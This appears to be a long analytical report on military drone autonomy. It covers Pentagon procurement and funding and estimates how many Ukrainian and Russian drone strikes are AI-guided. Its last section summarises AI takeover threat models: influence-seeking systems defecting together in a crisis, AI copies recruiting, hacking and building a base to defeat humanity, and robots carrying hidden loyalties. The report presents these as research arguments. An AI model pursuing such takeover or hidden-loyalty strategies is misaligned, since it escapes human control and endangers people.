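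A National Guard regiment claims to have carried out the first combat mission by a ground robot with AI. The robot drove nearly 20 km without an operator's intervention, according to UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* (2026). Soldiers had first scanned the route with a laser to build a 3D model, and the robot used cameras and other sensors to navigate and detect obstacles. This is a clear advance on crossing short gaps, but someone has to scan each route beforehand, and new craters can put the model out of date. The soldiers said the software let operators concentrate on mines and enemy drones, so the operator was still on duty.

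The ministry had contracted more than 22,000 ground robots by July, nearly twice as many as in all of 2025, according to *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026). It also reported a continuing need for trained operators.

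## Replicator and the programmes that followed it

A contract for 22,000 ground robots shows how many were ordered, and fewer may have reached the front. The gap between quoted figures and machines in use is wider in the United States, where officials often cite numbers for drones that nobody has built or paid for yet. A US military programme normally passes through five stages: officials announce a goal, Congress provides the money, the Pentagon signs contracts, manufacturers deliver the machines, and troops use them in combat. Replicator, the Pentagon's first attempt to field thousands of expendable drones quickly, fell behind between contract and delivery. In December 2026 its successor had still not received most of its funding.

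### Hundreds instead of thousands

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, announced Replicator in August 2023. She promised "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, cheap enough that commanders could accept losing them. The systems were meant to offset China's advantage in numbers. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, led the programme. According to The Washington Times (2025), Hicks planned to spend $1 billion over two years.

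The Pentagon has kept the exact target and the number delivered secret. The best public account comes from T.S. Allen, a former director of the programme's drone section, who spoke on Brookings' panel *Replicator and Beyond* (2025) in the month of the deadline. He said that by the time he left, a couple of months earlier, his team had delivered hundreds of drones and put thousands more on contract.

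Critics who say that only hundreds arrived often cite a Congressional Research Service report that relied on one unnamed former official, who may have been Allen. But DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* attributes the same estimate to several current and former officials, so it is probably right. "Multiple thousands" means at least 2,000, so a total in the hundreds would be less than half the goal.

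Allen called the result "a win and sort of mission accomplished". The headline of Maher (2025), *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*, omits "sort of". Allen's main example was an Army brigade that had no modern drones until Replicator supplied some. In exercises, its commander found that they were among his most lethal weapons. The brigade's staff then spent about an hour listing what still needed fixing. Allen conceded that land forces probably needed about ten times as many drones as Replicator delivered.

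William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, which favours a more restrained American foreign policy and publishes Responsible Statecraft, called the delays "totally predictable". He argued in Responsible Statecraft's *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting* that the Pentagon should focus less on speed and more on testing new weapons before buying them in bulk.

Replicator failed to meet Hicks's public goal, because drones still on an assembly line do not count as fielded. Its defenders also say that the Pentagon learned from it how to buy faster. That claim is harder to check, and the Pentagon later told The Washington Times (2025) that Replicator had not been a template for its current reforms. But the Trump administration had a political reason to play down a programme it inherited from President Biden.

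### Why the drones came late

Most published explanations go back to a Wall Street Journal investigation, which Responsible Statecraft summarises. Defense One's *The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* gives much the same explanations in similar words, so it is probably not independent confirmation.

Some designs were unfinished, or existed only as a concept, when the Pentagon selected them. This was partly deliberate. Aditi Kumar, the DIU's former second-in-command, said at the Brookings event that the team combined weapons ready for mass production with riskier new systems. Choosing the new systems gave young companies a reason to build factories, but it was a poor way to meet a two-year deadline.

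Production was also slow for weapons that already worked. The Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, had been used in combat in Ukraine, but Kumar recalled that output was still in single digits when it was chosen for Replicator. If contracts and new machinery take up the first year of a two-year programme, a factory has to build about 170 drones a month in the second year to deliver 2,000.

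Price limited the numbers too. Responsible Statecraft puts the Switchblade 600 at well over $100,000, so even the whole $1 billion would have bought fewer than 10,000. The article contrasts this with Ukrainian drones that cost as little as $300, but those fly much shorter distances and carry smaller charges.

Connecting the drones to existing command systems caused further delays. A headquarters needs to see where its drones are, receive their video and send them orders. If every manufacturer supplies its own control station, staff have to watch several screens and copy coordinates between them. For an army with ten types of drone and three command programs, engineers may have to build and maintain 30 separate connections, but a common standard reduces that to 13, one for each type of drone and each program.

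The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could direct many different drones at once, without which each drone needs its own operator. Even when every drone is connected to headquarters, the software has to divide the work among them, taking into account that a boat cannot reach an inland target, that one drone may have 20 minutes of battery left, and that another may carry a warhead too small for a tank.

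Kumar said that thousands of pieces of hardware were "not that helpful" to a commander who had to coordinate them, so the DIU spent much of its effort on data and control software. That work was still at an early stage at the deadline. In the summer of 2025 a software fault caused autonomous boats to collide during a test off California, and the DIU paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, the software's supplier, according to Responsible Statecraft. Kumar reasonably regarded such accidents as a normal part of testing, but they show that the software was not ready for thousands of machines.

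Some causes of the delay had little to do with technology. One former official told The Washington Times that the new administration treated Replicator as an extremely low priority in early 2025. Another said the armed services bought fewer drones during the change of administration and the DIU had to make up the difference. These problems can explain only the last months of the delay.

### What a Switchblade 600 does by itself

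Hicks promised autonomous systems, but the Switchblade 600, Replicator's best-known purchase, normally leaves the choice of target to a person.

Soldiers launch the weapon from a tube, and its software flies it to the area they have marked. There it circles and sends video to an operator with a tablet, who has to find and identify the target. The target may be a vehicle that a reconnaissance crew has already reported. The operator marks the target on the screen and orders the attack. Terminal guidance then steers the weapon to the target, although the operator can still call off the attack if the radio link holds.

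The Switchblade therefore automates navigation and terminal guidance, but not target selection. Used this way, it is semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09. It also does little to reduce the number of people required, since each weapon in the air needs an operator's attention.

Through Replicator, the brigade Allen described also received Ghost-X and C-100 reconnaissance drones, which would count towards Hicks's total of autonomous systems but do not attack anything. The Marines got Altius-600 loitering munitions. Anduril, the maker, said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each target for that family of weapons. Allen expected the programme's largest effect to be at sea, where it helped the Navy to buy uncrewed boats. Parts of Replicator remain secret, but on the public evidence it delivered few if any weapons that troops would use without choosing the target themselves.

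A software update could change that without any new drones. Defense One reports that the Pentagon now focuses more on software that it can install on any cheap airframe.

### From $225.9 million to $54.6 billion

In 2025 the Pentagon transferred Replicator to a new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), within U.S. Special Operations Command. DAWG's budget for fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September 2026, was $225.9 million. For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much.

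The ratio exaggerates the increase. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose (*Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight*) that $53.6 billion would cover "all unmanned efforts", including maintenance and training, so some of it would probably replace money that other offices would have requested. DAWG would also have up to five years to spend it. Spread evenly over five years, the request comes to about $10.9 billion a year, or 48 times the 2026 budget.

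The starting figure is also too low. Senator Roger Wicker told a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing that Congress had set aside $2.5 billion for small drones in 2025, in a separate law that also funded DAWG (*To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base*, 2026).

It is still a huge request for a small office. NDTV Profit's *Trump's $1.5 Trillion Defense Plan Draws Rare Republican Pushback* reported in April that the Pentagon had given little justification for it. Todd Harrison, a budget expert at the American Enterprise Institute, said the Pentagon did not seem to have a complete plan for the money in the whole defence request.

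Only about $1 billion of the $54.6 billion was in the regular defence budget. The administration wanted Congress to approve the other 98 percent through reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget law pass the Senate with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes. The Republicans could then have passed it without any Democrats, but only if very few of their own members voted against it.

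### What Congress had approved by December

By early December 2026 Congress had approved none of the money that depended on reconciliation.

The House had taken two preliminary steps in the summer, according to Financial Express' *The Pentagon’s $1.5 trn bill*. It voted 216 to 212 for a defence authorisation bill, which sets policy and spending limits but provides no money. It also passed a reconciliation framework that allowed $60 billion for the military, not the $350 billion the administration wanted. With the same share of the smaller sum, DAWG would have received about $9 billion. Even that was optimistic, because the framework was meant largely to pay for the war with Iran.

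The prospects then got worse. In October defence officials were already working on an overall budget closer to $1.1 trillion than the $1.5 trillion President Trump had requested, according to a Politico report summarised in Rainey's *Pentagon Lowers Its Sights on $1.5 Trillion Budget Request* (2026). In November the Democrats won both chambers of the next Congress. IBTimes UK's *Trump's $1.5 Trillion Defence Budget Faces Democratic Blockade*, relaying Bloomberg, reported that they were considering a defence budget of about $1 trillion.

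The government was running on a temporary funding law that expired on 11 December. Such laws usually continue spending at the previous year's rate, so DAWG was probably funded by something like its 2026 budget and whatever remained from the 2025 law. Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reported that at the beginning of December negotiators had not agreed on the total for defence, and that reconciliation seemed to have reached a dead end.

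The same impasse threatens the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer by 1 October 2027. Its start-up money was supposed to come from the reconciliation bill (Myers, 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*).

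A new command of this kind also needs a change in the law, and Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports uncertain support for it in the authorisation bill. An internal memo of 30 November, obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), states that Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. Those powers might be enough to open a headquarters, but not to buy drones worth tens of billions of dollars. The memo describes the command's task as building "unmanned capabilities", so the word "autonomous" in its name does not mean that its weapons will choose their own targets.

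### Small drones with pilots

The Drone Dominance programme is already funded, with $1.1 billion from the 2025 law. Companies bring small attack drones to a competition called a Gauntlet, soldiers fly and score them, and the Pentagon buys from the winners. On 5 March 2026 the programme's manager, Travis Metz, told the Senate committee that the first winners would get orders for 30,000 drones within days and deliver them within five months.

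Tech Times' *Pentagon FPV Attack Drone Orders Hit 20,000, Trail 30,000 Target* (2026) and Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, took later figures from the programme's public order tracker:

| Date in 2026 | Ordered | Shipped or delivered | Formally accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early June | 20,000 | about 2,960 | 1,040 |
| 25 August | 22,320 | 13,440 | Not all; some awaited inspection |

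By late August the Pentagon had received 60 percent of the drones it had ordered and 45 percent of those Metz had promised. Only three of the 11 companies had delivered their full orders. All the drones from three companies, including Skycutter, the winner of the competition, were awaiting inspection. Roblin thinks a shortage of parts probably caused the delays, because American law bars the Chinese motors, batteries and chips that make Ukrainian and Russian drones cheap.

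The overall target has fallen as well. The programme initially aimed to buy 340,000 drones, according to Kyiv Independent's *Export hurdles and visa waits for Ukrainian companies*. By September 2026 the goal was more than 200,000 by 2027, according to *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026). The Pentagon had 22,320 on order and planned to buy about 60,000 more from the winners of the second competition, which leaves nearly 118,000 for the remaining rounds. Ukraine's army was using more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, so the 13,440 delivered by August would have lasted it about two days.

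The drones have improved. Harper reports that only 24 percent flew 10 kilometres in the first competition, while in the second all 11 models that soldiers tested at long distance reached 15 kilometres.

These purchases increase the number of uncrewed weapons much more than the number of autonomous ones. A Ukrainian-designed drone that a pilot controls through an optical fibre won the first round with 99.3 points out of 100. Soldiers flew it through heavy jamming after two hours of training. Favouring a piloted drone makes sense if the army has enough pilots.

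The second round may have brought in more automation. Perennial Autonomy, which makes the Hornet, won the long-range category, though Harper does not say which drone it entered. In November the programme tested reusable bomber drones from eight suppliers, six of them Ukrainian, according to Shephard Media's *Pentagon’s bomber UAV trials test how fast industry can respond*. The plan was to spend $30 million on up to 1,200 of them, or $25,000 each.

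### Larger drones and combat aircraft

LUCAS, a copy of the Iranian-designed Shahed-136, is one of the newer weapons and reached combat quickly. At the March hearing Wicker said American forces had just used it in combat for the first time, against Iran. Senator Jack Reed spoke of hundreds of one-way attack drones in the first days of the war, but it is unclear whether all were American or were LUCAS. Defense One reports that Shield AI, an American company, is adding its piloting software to LUCAS. The software could automate more than navigation, though nothing published shows that it selects targets.

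ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* reports that in November the Pentagon said it had sent more than 1,300 one-way attack drones and over 100 uncrewed boats and underwater vessels to its Middle East command in 2026. The same $782 million effort included more than 24,000 systems for defence against drones, about 95 percent of the items. The Pentagon's claim to have delivered thousands of systems is therefore little evidence of its ability to attack.

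Uncrewed combat aircraft are much larger and will arrive in much smaller numbers. The U.S. Air Force placed a production order in June 2026 that should give it more than 150 by the end of the decade, or about 40 a year. As with the test aircraft, a person is supposed to make every decision to release a weapon.

### How far each programme has got

| Programme | Announced | Funded | Contracted | Delivered | Used in combat |
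|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | "Multiple thousands" by August 2025 | About $1 billion planned over two years | Thousands, according to Allen | Hundreds by mid-2025 | Not public |
| DAWG | $54.6 billion requested for 2027 | $225.9 million for 2026, plus money from the 2025 law | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Drone Dominance | 340,000 drones, later more than 200,000 | $1.1 billion | 22,320 by August 2026; about 60,000 more planned | 13,440 by August 2026, not all accepted | None reported |
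| One-way attack drones for the Middle East | No public target | Part of $782 million | Not public | More than 1,300 in 2026 | Yes, LUCAS against Iran |
| Uncrewed combat aircraft | More than 150 by the end of the decade | Depends on yearly budgets | Production order of June 2026 | Test aircraft | No |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some machines and some money twice. DAWG took over Replicator's contracts, and its 2027 request covers nearly all uncrewed programmes. The delivery figures do not show how many drones remain, because troops have fired some at Iran and may have used up others in training.

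## Estimating the autonomous share of a force

Pilots fly most of the drones in the Pentagon's delivery figures, so those figures don't show how much of the force is autonomous. Estimating that share requires choosing what to count, such as weapons bought or targets hit, and which function software must perform for a weapon to qualify as autonomous. The choice of what to count can change the answer twentyfold. In October 2026 roughly 1 percent of Russia's attack drones probably navigated by themselves, but those drones carried something like 20 percent of the total explosive.

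### What each unit leaves out

Purchases are the easiest to count because contracts leave records. The 10,000 AI-guided drones that Ukraine began buying in 2024 were 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million on order. But each drone counts as one purchase, whether it flies a hundred missions as a reusable bomber, hits a tank or fails on the ground.

Purchase figures also understate the effect of a better weapon. If a fraction *x* of the drones an army launches have guidance, and these hit *k* times as often as the others, their share of all hits is *kx* / (*kx* + 1 − *x*). In 2025 Breaking Defense considered a case in which half of Ukraine's drones that year, about a million, had guidance and hit three or four times as often. With *k* = 4, that half would score 80 percent of the hits. It expected "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power", which is far too high, because hits would rise only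 2.5-fold if the total stayed at 2 million drones.

Launch counts measure how many drones a force uses over a period, not how many it has at one time. Since March 2026 Ukrainian units have reported their missions in Mission Control, part of the DELTA battlefield software. By 1 October drone operators had reported more than 3 million strike missions, according to UA.News' *In September, Mission Control recorded more than 1.8 million mission results* (2026), or about 430,000 a month. If each mission lasts half an hour, only about 300 strike drones are in the air at an average moment. If the army stores two weeks' supply, it has about 200,000 more, which cannot be used until someone arms them.

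Hits are closer to what matters in a war, but counting them treats all targets alike and leaves out weapons that missed. Destructive capacity would be the best unit, but nobody publishes it, and the weight of explosive is a crude substitute.

Russia's drones show how much this matters. It launched 6,473 Shahed-type drones in October, according to UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026). Ukrainian intelligence believes Russia plans to make 7.3 million FPV drones this year, as Online.UA's *Russia urgently deploys 4 more regiments, 24 divisions and 162 batteries* (2026) reports, which is about 608,000 a month. Russia also launches some 35,000 Molniya and Lancet drones a month, judging by one week in the autumn. Suppose that each small drone carries 2 kg of explosive and each Shahed 50 kg:

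| Type | Drones a month | Share of drones | Explosive | Share of explosive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shahed-type | 6,473 | 1% | 324 tonnes | 20% |
| FPV, Molniya and Lancet | about 643,000 | 99% | 1,287 tonnes | 80% |

Most Shahed-type drones fly a programmed route, so the first row is a fair approximation of the drones that navigate by themselves. The second row uses planned production rather than launches, and Russia may not meet that plan.

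Shahed-type drones could account for a larger share of the explosive, because some carry more of it. In October, Ukraine stopped 89 percent of the ordinary ones, 66 percent of the jet-powered ones and 75 percent overall. These rates imply that about 3,900 of the 6,473 were jet-powered. If all of those carried 90 kg, like the Geran-5, Shahed-type drones would account for 27 percent of the explosive. But explosive weight exaggerates their effect at the front, because 2 kg exploding on a tank's engine does more damage than 50 kg exploding in a field.

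### How many launches become hits

The verified hits reported in UA.News' *Since the beginning of the year, the defense forces have struck more* (2026) add up to about 1.43 million from March to September. With 3 million strike missions in the same months, that is 48 hits per 100 missions. Units separately reported nearly 500,000 interception missions. If the hits include Russian drones brought down on those missions, the interceptions must be added to the mission total, and the rate falls to 41 hits per 100 missions.

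The Unmanned Systems Forces, the drone branch of Ukraine's military, publish both numbers for their own units. In October they flew about 151,500 strike sorties and hit 64,807 targets, or 43 targets per 100 sorties, according to UA.News' *One target down every 41 seconds* (2026). This is a better comparison because both figures cover the same units and month. It still isn't a hit rate for a single drone, since a bomber can hit several targets on one sortie and one tank may require several FPV drones.

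Officials also disagree on how much of the fighting drones do. Late in 2025, Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said drones accounted for about 60 percent of all strikes, according to Censor.NET's *At this stage of war, drones account for about 60% of all*. The defence ministry credited them with more than 80 percent of confirmed targets in 2025, according to *Ukraina sier at droner nå ødelegger over 80 % av fiendens mål*, a report on the games site Gamereactor. By September 2026 the former defence minister was claiming 95 percent, Thomas reported.

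Some of this may be real growth. But the estimates of 60 and 80 percent cover much the same period, so the gap between them probably reflects different ways of counting. For example, drone hits may be counted more fully because video can confirm them more easily than artillery hits. If software guides 20 percent of drone hits, it guides 18 percent of all hits when drones account for 90 percent of the total, and 12 percent when they account for 60 percent.

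### Bounding the tenfold rise

Ukraine says that successful strikes with AI guidance have risen tenfold since the beginning of the year, but it has not published the starting number. The claim appeared in the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones with AI*, probably on 8 September, so August is the last full month it could cover. Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says* leaves out the word "successful", which changes the claim from one about hits to one about launches.

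The ministry's claim of a tenfold rise implies an upper limit on AI-guided hits in January. Verified drone hits of all kinds totalled 252,460 in August, so if the rise was from January to August, at most 25,246 of January's 105,800 hits were AI-guided, or 24 percent. If the ministry was comparing January with June, when there were about 200,000 hits, the limit is about 20,000, or 19 percent.

Below that limit, the August share would be about 4.2 times January's, since the total number of hits also rose. The last column converts hits into launches by assuming that guided drones hit twice as often as the others, a ratio at the low end of what their makers claim.

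| AI-guided share of hits in January | AI-guided hits in January | AI-guided hits in August | Share of August hits | Share of August launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 530 | 5,300 | 2% | 1% |
| 1% | 1,060 | 10,600 | 4% | 2% |
| 5% | 5,300 | 52,900 | 21% | 12% |
| 10% | 10,600 | 105,800 | 42% | 27% |
| 24% | 25,200 | 252,460 | 100% | 100% |

With June in place of August, a January share of 1 percent becomes about 5 percent, and 5 percent becomes 26.

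The rows for 1 and 5 percent are the most plausible. In 2024 guided drones were 0.5 percent of purchases, or about 1 percent of hits if they hit twice as often as other drones. A 1 percent share in January would therefore mean almost no progress since 2024, but Ukraine clearly made some.

At the other end, a share of 42 percent in August would be hard to reconcile with the ministry's remark that AI guidance "needs to be scaled up". The spread of fibre-optic drones also makes so high a share less likely. They now make up 70 percent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth (Vivdych 2026, *20% to 70%*). If all of Ukraine's forces used fibre-optic drones at that rate and none of those drones had AI guidance, at most 30 percent of launches could be AI-guided. At twice the hit rate of other drones, AI-guided drones would then make up at most 46 percent of hits, and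 January's share could not have exceeded 11 percent. Both assumptions about fibre-optic drones are doubtful, because the National Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces and a drone can have both a fibre and tracking software.

The true share could also be lower than the table suggests. If nearly all the growth came from Hornets, of which Ukraine launched about 3,300 a month over the summer, and 43 percent of them hit, they would have made about 1,400 hits a month. A rise from 140 to 1,400 would satisfy the claim, but 1,400 is less than 1 percent of August's hits. The claim alone does not rule this out, but it is unlikely because the ministry says its forces use more than 70 different systems with AI or computer vision to strike targets.

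### Why the pace says little about 2027

A tenfold rise in eight months is a doubling about every 2.4 months. If that rate continued from a share of 21 percent, and the total number of hits stayed level, software would be guiding every hit in less than six months. From 4 percent it would take 11 months. Growth would normally slow well before then, as the remaining uses became less suitable for software guidance.

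Starting from a low base also exaggerates the pace. An army with one unit using the software can increase its use tenfold by equipping nine more units of similar size. Quadrupling 53,000 hits a month would take far more. It would require 212,000 guided hits a month, or about 280,000 guided drones if three-quarters of them hit. At that rate, the largest known order, for 50,000 Shrikes, would last just over five days.

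Part of the rise may come from better record-keeping. Monthly entries in Mission Control rose more than ninefold in nine months, from about 196,000 to over 1.8 million, but the fighting did not increase ninefold. Syrskyi counted about 339,000 drone missions in December 2025, according to LIGA.net's *Syrskyi*, so the system evidently missed a large part of them at the start of the year. Mission Control now also covers artillery, and air-defence units are joining. The recorded number of AI-guided strikes will rise if more units report them or label them as such, even if units carry out no more of them than before.

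The series of verified hits may have the same problem. Its daily average jumped 35 percent in March, when Ukraine began using Mission Control in earnest. Better weather probably explains some of this. Yet from November 2025 to April 2026 the drone missions Syrskyi reported rose only 17 percent, from 304,000 to 357,000, while targets hit nearly doubled. Either crews became much more accurate over the winter or the army became much better at recording hits, and probably both happened.

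With only two data points, one of them secret, we also can't tell whether most of the increase came early or late. Monthly figures for AI-guided hits would show this, and the ministry must have them if it can calculate a ratio.

### A small class of weapons

An average over all drones doesn't show how unevenly armies use automation. Online.UA reported that Ukraine hit 424 targets with "middle strike" weapons in April 2026, at distances of 20 to 250 km. That was 0.3 percent of the month's verified hits. Even if software had guided all of those attacks and chosen every target, they would have added less than half a percentage point to the autonomous share of Ukraine's hits.

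The class has probably grown a great deal since. Janes' source described about 3,300 Hornet launches a month, nearly eight times the number of middle-strike hits in April. If 43 percent of those Hornets hit something, they alone made more than three times as many hits as the whole class did in April. The figures cover different periods, though, and the two sources may define the class differently.

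Most of the drones that attack trucks on supply roads far behind the front may well have AI guidance, therefore, while soldiers at the front are much more likely to meet a drone that a pilot controls through a fibre-optic cable. A national average of either 4 or 21 percent is misleading as a guide to the drones that attack Russian fuel tankers in Crimea.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

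The share is much smaller for weapons that select targets. McAuliffe (2026) writes in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* that there are no reliable estimates of how many drones are fully autonomous, but she judges that they make up a small percentage. The available figures support her judgment.

If every Ukrainian Hornet drone chose its own target, which some accounts contradict, Hornets alone would put the autonomous share at about 0.8 percent of the 430,000 strike missions a month. Other Ukrainian drones may also select targets, so 1 percent is a reasonable high estimate. The low estimate is zero, because a person may approve every Hornet attack and Ukraine's official position is that it fields no weapons that choose their own targets.

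In Russia's case, Beskrestnov reported dozens of autonomous Molniyas a day around Zaporizhzhia in October. Russia launched 7,947 Molniya and Lancet drones in the week from 29 October, or about 1,135 a day, according to UA.News' *The Ukrainian Armed Forces neutralized nearly 91% of Russian "Molniya" and "Lancet"*. If "dozens" means between 24 and 100, the autonomous drones were 2 to 9 percent of the launches. Some of them probably only navigated by camera to fixed coordinates, so the share that selected targets is probably lower. But the launch figure covers the whole front and Beskrestnov's remark only one part of it, so his count may miss autonomous drones used elsewhere.

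Their share of the drones that got through could be much larger. Ukraine stopped 7,225 of the 7,947, which leaves 722. Suppose 50 a day were autonomous and half of these got through because jamming could not stop them. They would be 4 percent of the launches but 24 percent of the drones that got through. This is only an illustration, since no one has published how many autonomous Molniyas Ukraine stopped.

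The number of Gerans with target recognition is even less certain, because Rob Lee gave no figure in the remarks that UNN relayed. If all of the roughly 3,900 jet-powered Gerans launched in October selected their own targets, 60 percent of the Shahed-type drones launched that month would have done so. That is very unlikely, because investigators have found such software in only a few, and many of the targets are power stations and refineries, which don't move.

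That extreme assumption plus 100 autonomous Molniyas a day gives about 7,000 drones a month, or 1 percent of the roughly 650,000 attack drones that Russia planned to make or is known to have launched. The real share is probably several times smaller.

### Counting people

A share of personnel is the hardest to define, because machines do not fill posts. One could count the people who work with drones, of whom Ukraine has around 80,000. According to *Syrskyi*, Russia planned to double its drone troops in 2026 to more than 160,000.

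To compare these numbers with whole armed forces, this section uses round totals of 900,000 people for Ukraine, 1.5 million for Russia and 1.3 million on active duty for America. These are approximations, not a current count, but a 10 percent error in any of them would not change the overall comparison.

| Country | People in drone forces or drone operations | Assumed total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
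| Ukraine | about 80,000 | 900,000 | 9% |
| Russia, if it carried out its plan | more than 160,000 | 1.5 million | 11% |
| United States | No comparable figure | 1.3 million | Unknown |

About a tenth of Ukraine's military personnel help carry out roughly 60 to 95 percent of its strikes. The table measures dependence on drones, not automation. Russia plans to double its number of drone personnel, which suggests that using more drones still requires more people.

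Another approach is to estimate how many more people Ukraine would need without the guidance software. Suppose a guided hit takes crews half as much time as an ordinary one. If software guides 4 percent of hits, Ukraine would need about 2 percent more drone personnel, or some 1,700 people, to score as many hits without it. If software guides 21 percent, Ukraine would need about 12 percent more, or 9,400 people. These increases equal between 0.2 and 1 percent of the whole armed forces. The upper figure is probably too high even on these assumptions, since many of the 80,000 drone personnel work in reconnaissance or supply.

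The calculation isn't worth doing yet for the United States. Drone Dominance had delivered 13,440 small attack drones by late August, about one for every 97 people on active duty, and pilots fly most of them.

### Which figures deserve the most trust

Wreckage is the best evidence that a function exists, because others can examine it too. But a wreck from Zaporizhzhia is not evidence of how many similar drones Russia launched, and investigators choose unusual wrecks to examine.

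Ukraine's verified hits come next in reliability, even though hits earn rewards, because the monthly figures are detailed enough for outsiders to check against other data. The total sets an upper limit on any claim about AI-guided hits, and it only needs to be roughly right for that purpose.

The 2024 purchase figure is also fairly reliable as a minimum, but Ukraine has adopted guidance so quickly since then that the figure is not much use as an estimate for 2026.

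The figure of 10,000 Hornets comes from one unnamed defence source who spoke to Rozouvan and was presumably in a position to know. The number is modest enough to be believable, but nobody has confirmed it independently. The claim that "most" of the strikes used AI guidance is imprecise, since it could mean 51 percent or 95 percent.

The ministry's tenfold claim is weaker evidence than its count of hits, though the same people produced both. The ministry gave no base figure, so the ratio can't be checked, and it published the claim while promoting the technology. The claim is still better evidence than manufacturers' forecasts, several of which have already proved wrong. A company that sells guidance modules gains customers if armies believe everyone else is about to use them.

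Numbers are least reliable when they come from statements about the enemy. Russian officials have reason to call Ukraine's drones uncontrolled, and Ukrainian officials have reason to emphasise Russia's progress when they ask allies for money. Syrskyi's figures for Russian production and recruitment are plans that Ukrainian intelligence says it has discovered, and Russia may not have fulfilled them. Claims that go against the speaker's interest are more credible, such as Beskrestnov's remark that Russia's optical navigation was still inaccurate.

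### Low and high estimates

The low and high estimates below, based on these figures and assumptions, mark a plausible range; only the zeros are strict limits. The estimates leave out target nomination because there is no public figure for how many of Israel's targets in Gaza a program first proposed. They also leave out the United States because it has not published how many drones it has launched or what their software did.

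| Function | What is counted | Low | High | Most uncertain assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Russian attack drones, October 2026 | 1% | 1.5%, with 100 Molniyas a day | Russia makes as many FPV drones as it planned |
| Navigation | Explosive those drones carry | 20% | 27% | Weight of the charges |
| Terminal guidance | Ukrainian drone hits, August 2026 | 4% | 21% | January's share was 1 to 5% |
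| Terminal guidance | Ukrainian strike launches, August 2026 | 2% | 12% | Guided drones hit twice as often |
| Target selection | Ukrainian strike launches, summer 2026 | 0% | 1% | Whether a person approves the Hornet's targets |
| Target selection | Russian attack drones, October 2026 | Just above 0% | 1% | How many Gerans and Molniyas select targets |
| Terminal guidance | Extra people Ukraine would need without it, as a share of its armed forces | 0.2% | 1% | A guided hit takes half the crew time |

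## What defection arguments assume about armed forces

Probably no more than about 1 percent of the attack drones in Ukraine choose their own targets. Whether that is reassuring depends on what share of an armed force AI systems would have to control to defeat people by turning on them together. The best-known arguments about such a defection don't specify that share, and some don't depend on AI systems controlling many weapons at the start.

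### From an ignored order to a million robots

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a "correlated automation failure" in *What failure looks like* (2019). Developers train AI systems by trying many versions and keeping those that perform well. A version that sought influence for its own sake would also perform well, because good work would earn it more responsibility. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems, but he found it very plausible that it would produce them.

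In his story, society comes to depend so heavily on automated companies, police forces and armies that it could not recover if many of them failed at once. The failure probably starts during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems misbehave under the strain, which puts others into conditions their training never covered. The influence-seeking ones then stop cooperating, because they now gain more from holding on to power than from being useful.

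Christiano wrote little about weapons in his post. He suggested that military leaders might one day give an order and find that nothing happens, but he did not say what share of the force this would involve or when it would happen. In the comments, Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, complained that the post obscured the role of robot armies, because every effective army would be robotic by then. Christiano agreed that robot armies were important to this story. But he expected people to lose control before machines could beat a united humanity in open war, because he thought there were easier ways to fail. He also thought it more likely than not that people would avoid the catastrophe.

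Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, is about whether AI systems would win if they attacked, not why they would attack. It estimates the number of AI systems, but not of weapons. Karnofsky assumes that training the first AI that can do any remote worker's job takes 10³⁰ calculations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. Equivalently, it could run about 300 million copies for a year each, more than 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces.

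Karnofsky expects AI systems to operate military drones and aircraft eventually, but he doesn't consider this strictly necessary. Copies of these systems could earn money, recruit or threaten people, and set up a protected base to develop weapons. They might also hack other people's equipment to use or disable it. His argument would still hold if armies kept a pilot for every drone.

Anyone planning a coup has so far needed soldiers who would go along with it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that leaders could replace those soldiers with machines loyal only to them. It adds that developers could build military robots that pass every security test but have a hidden loyalty.

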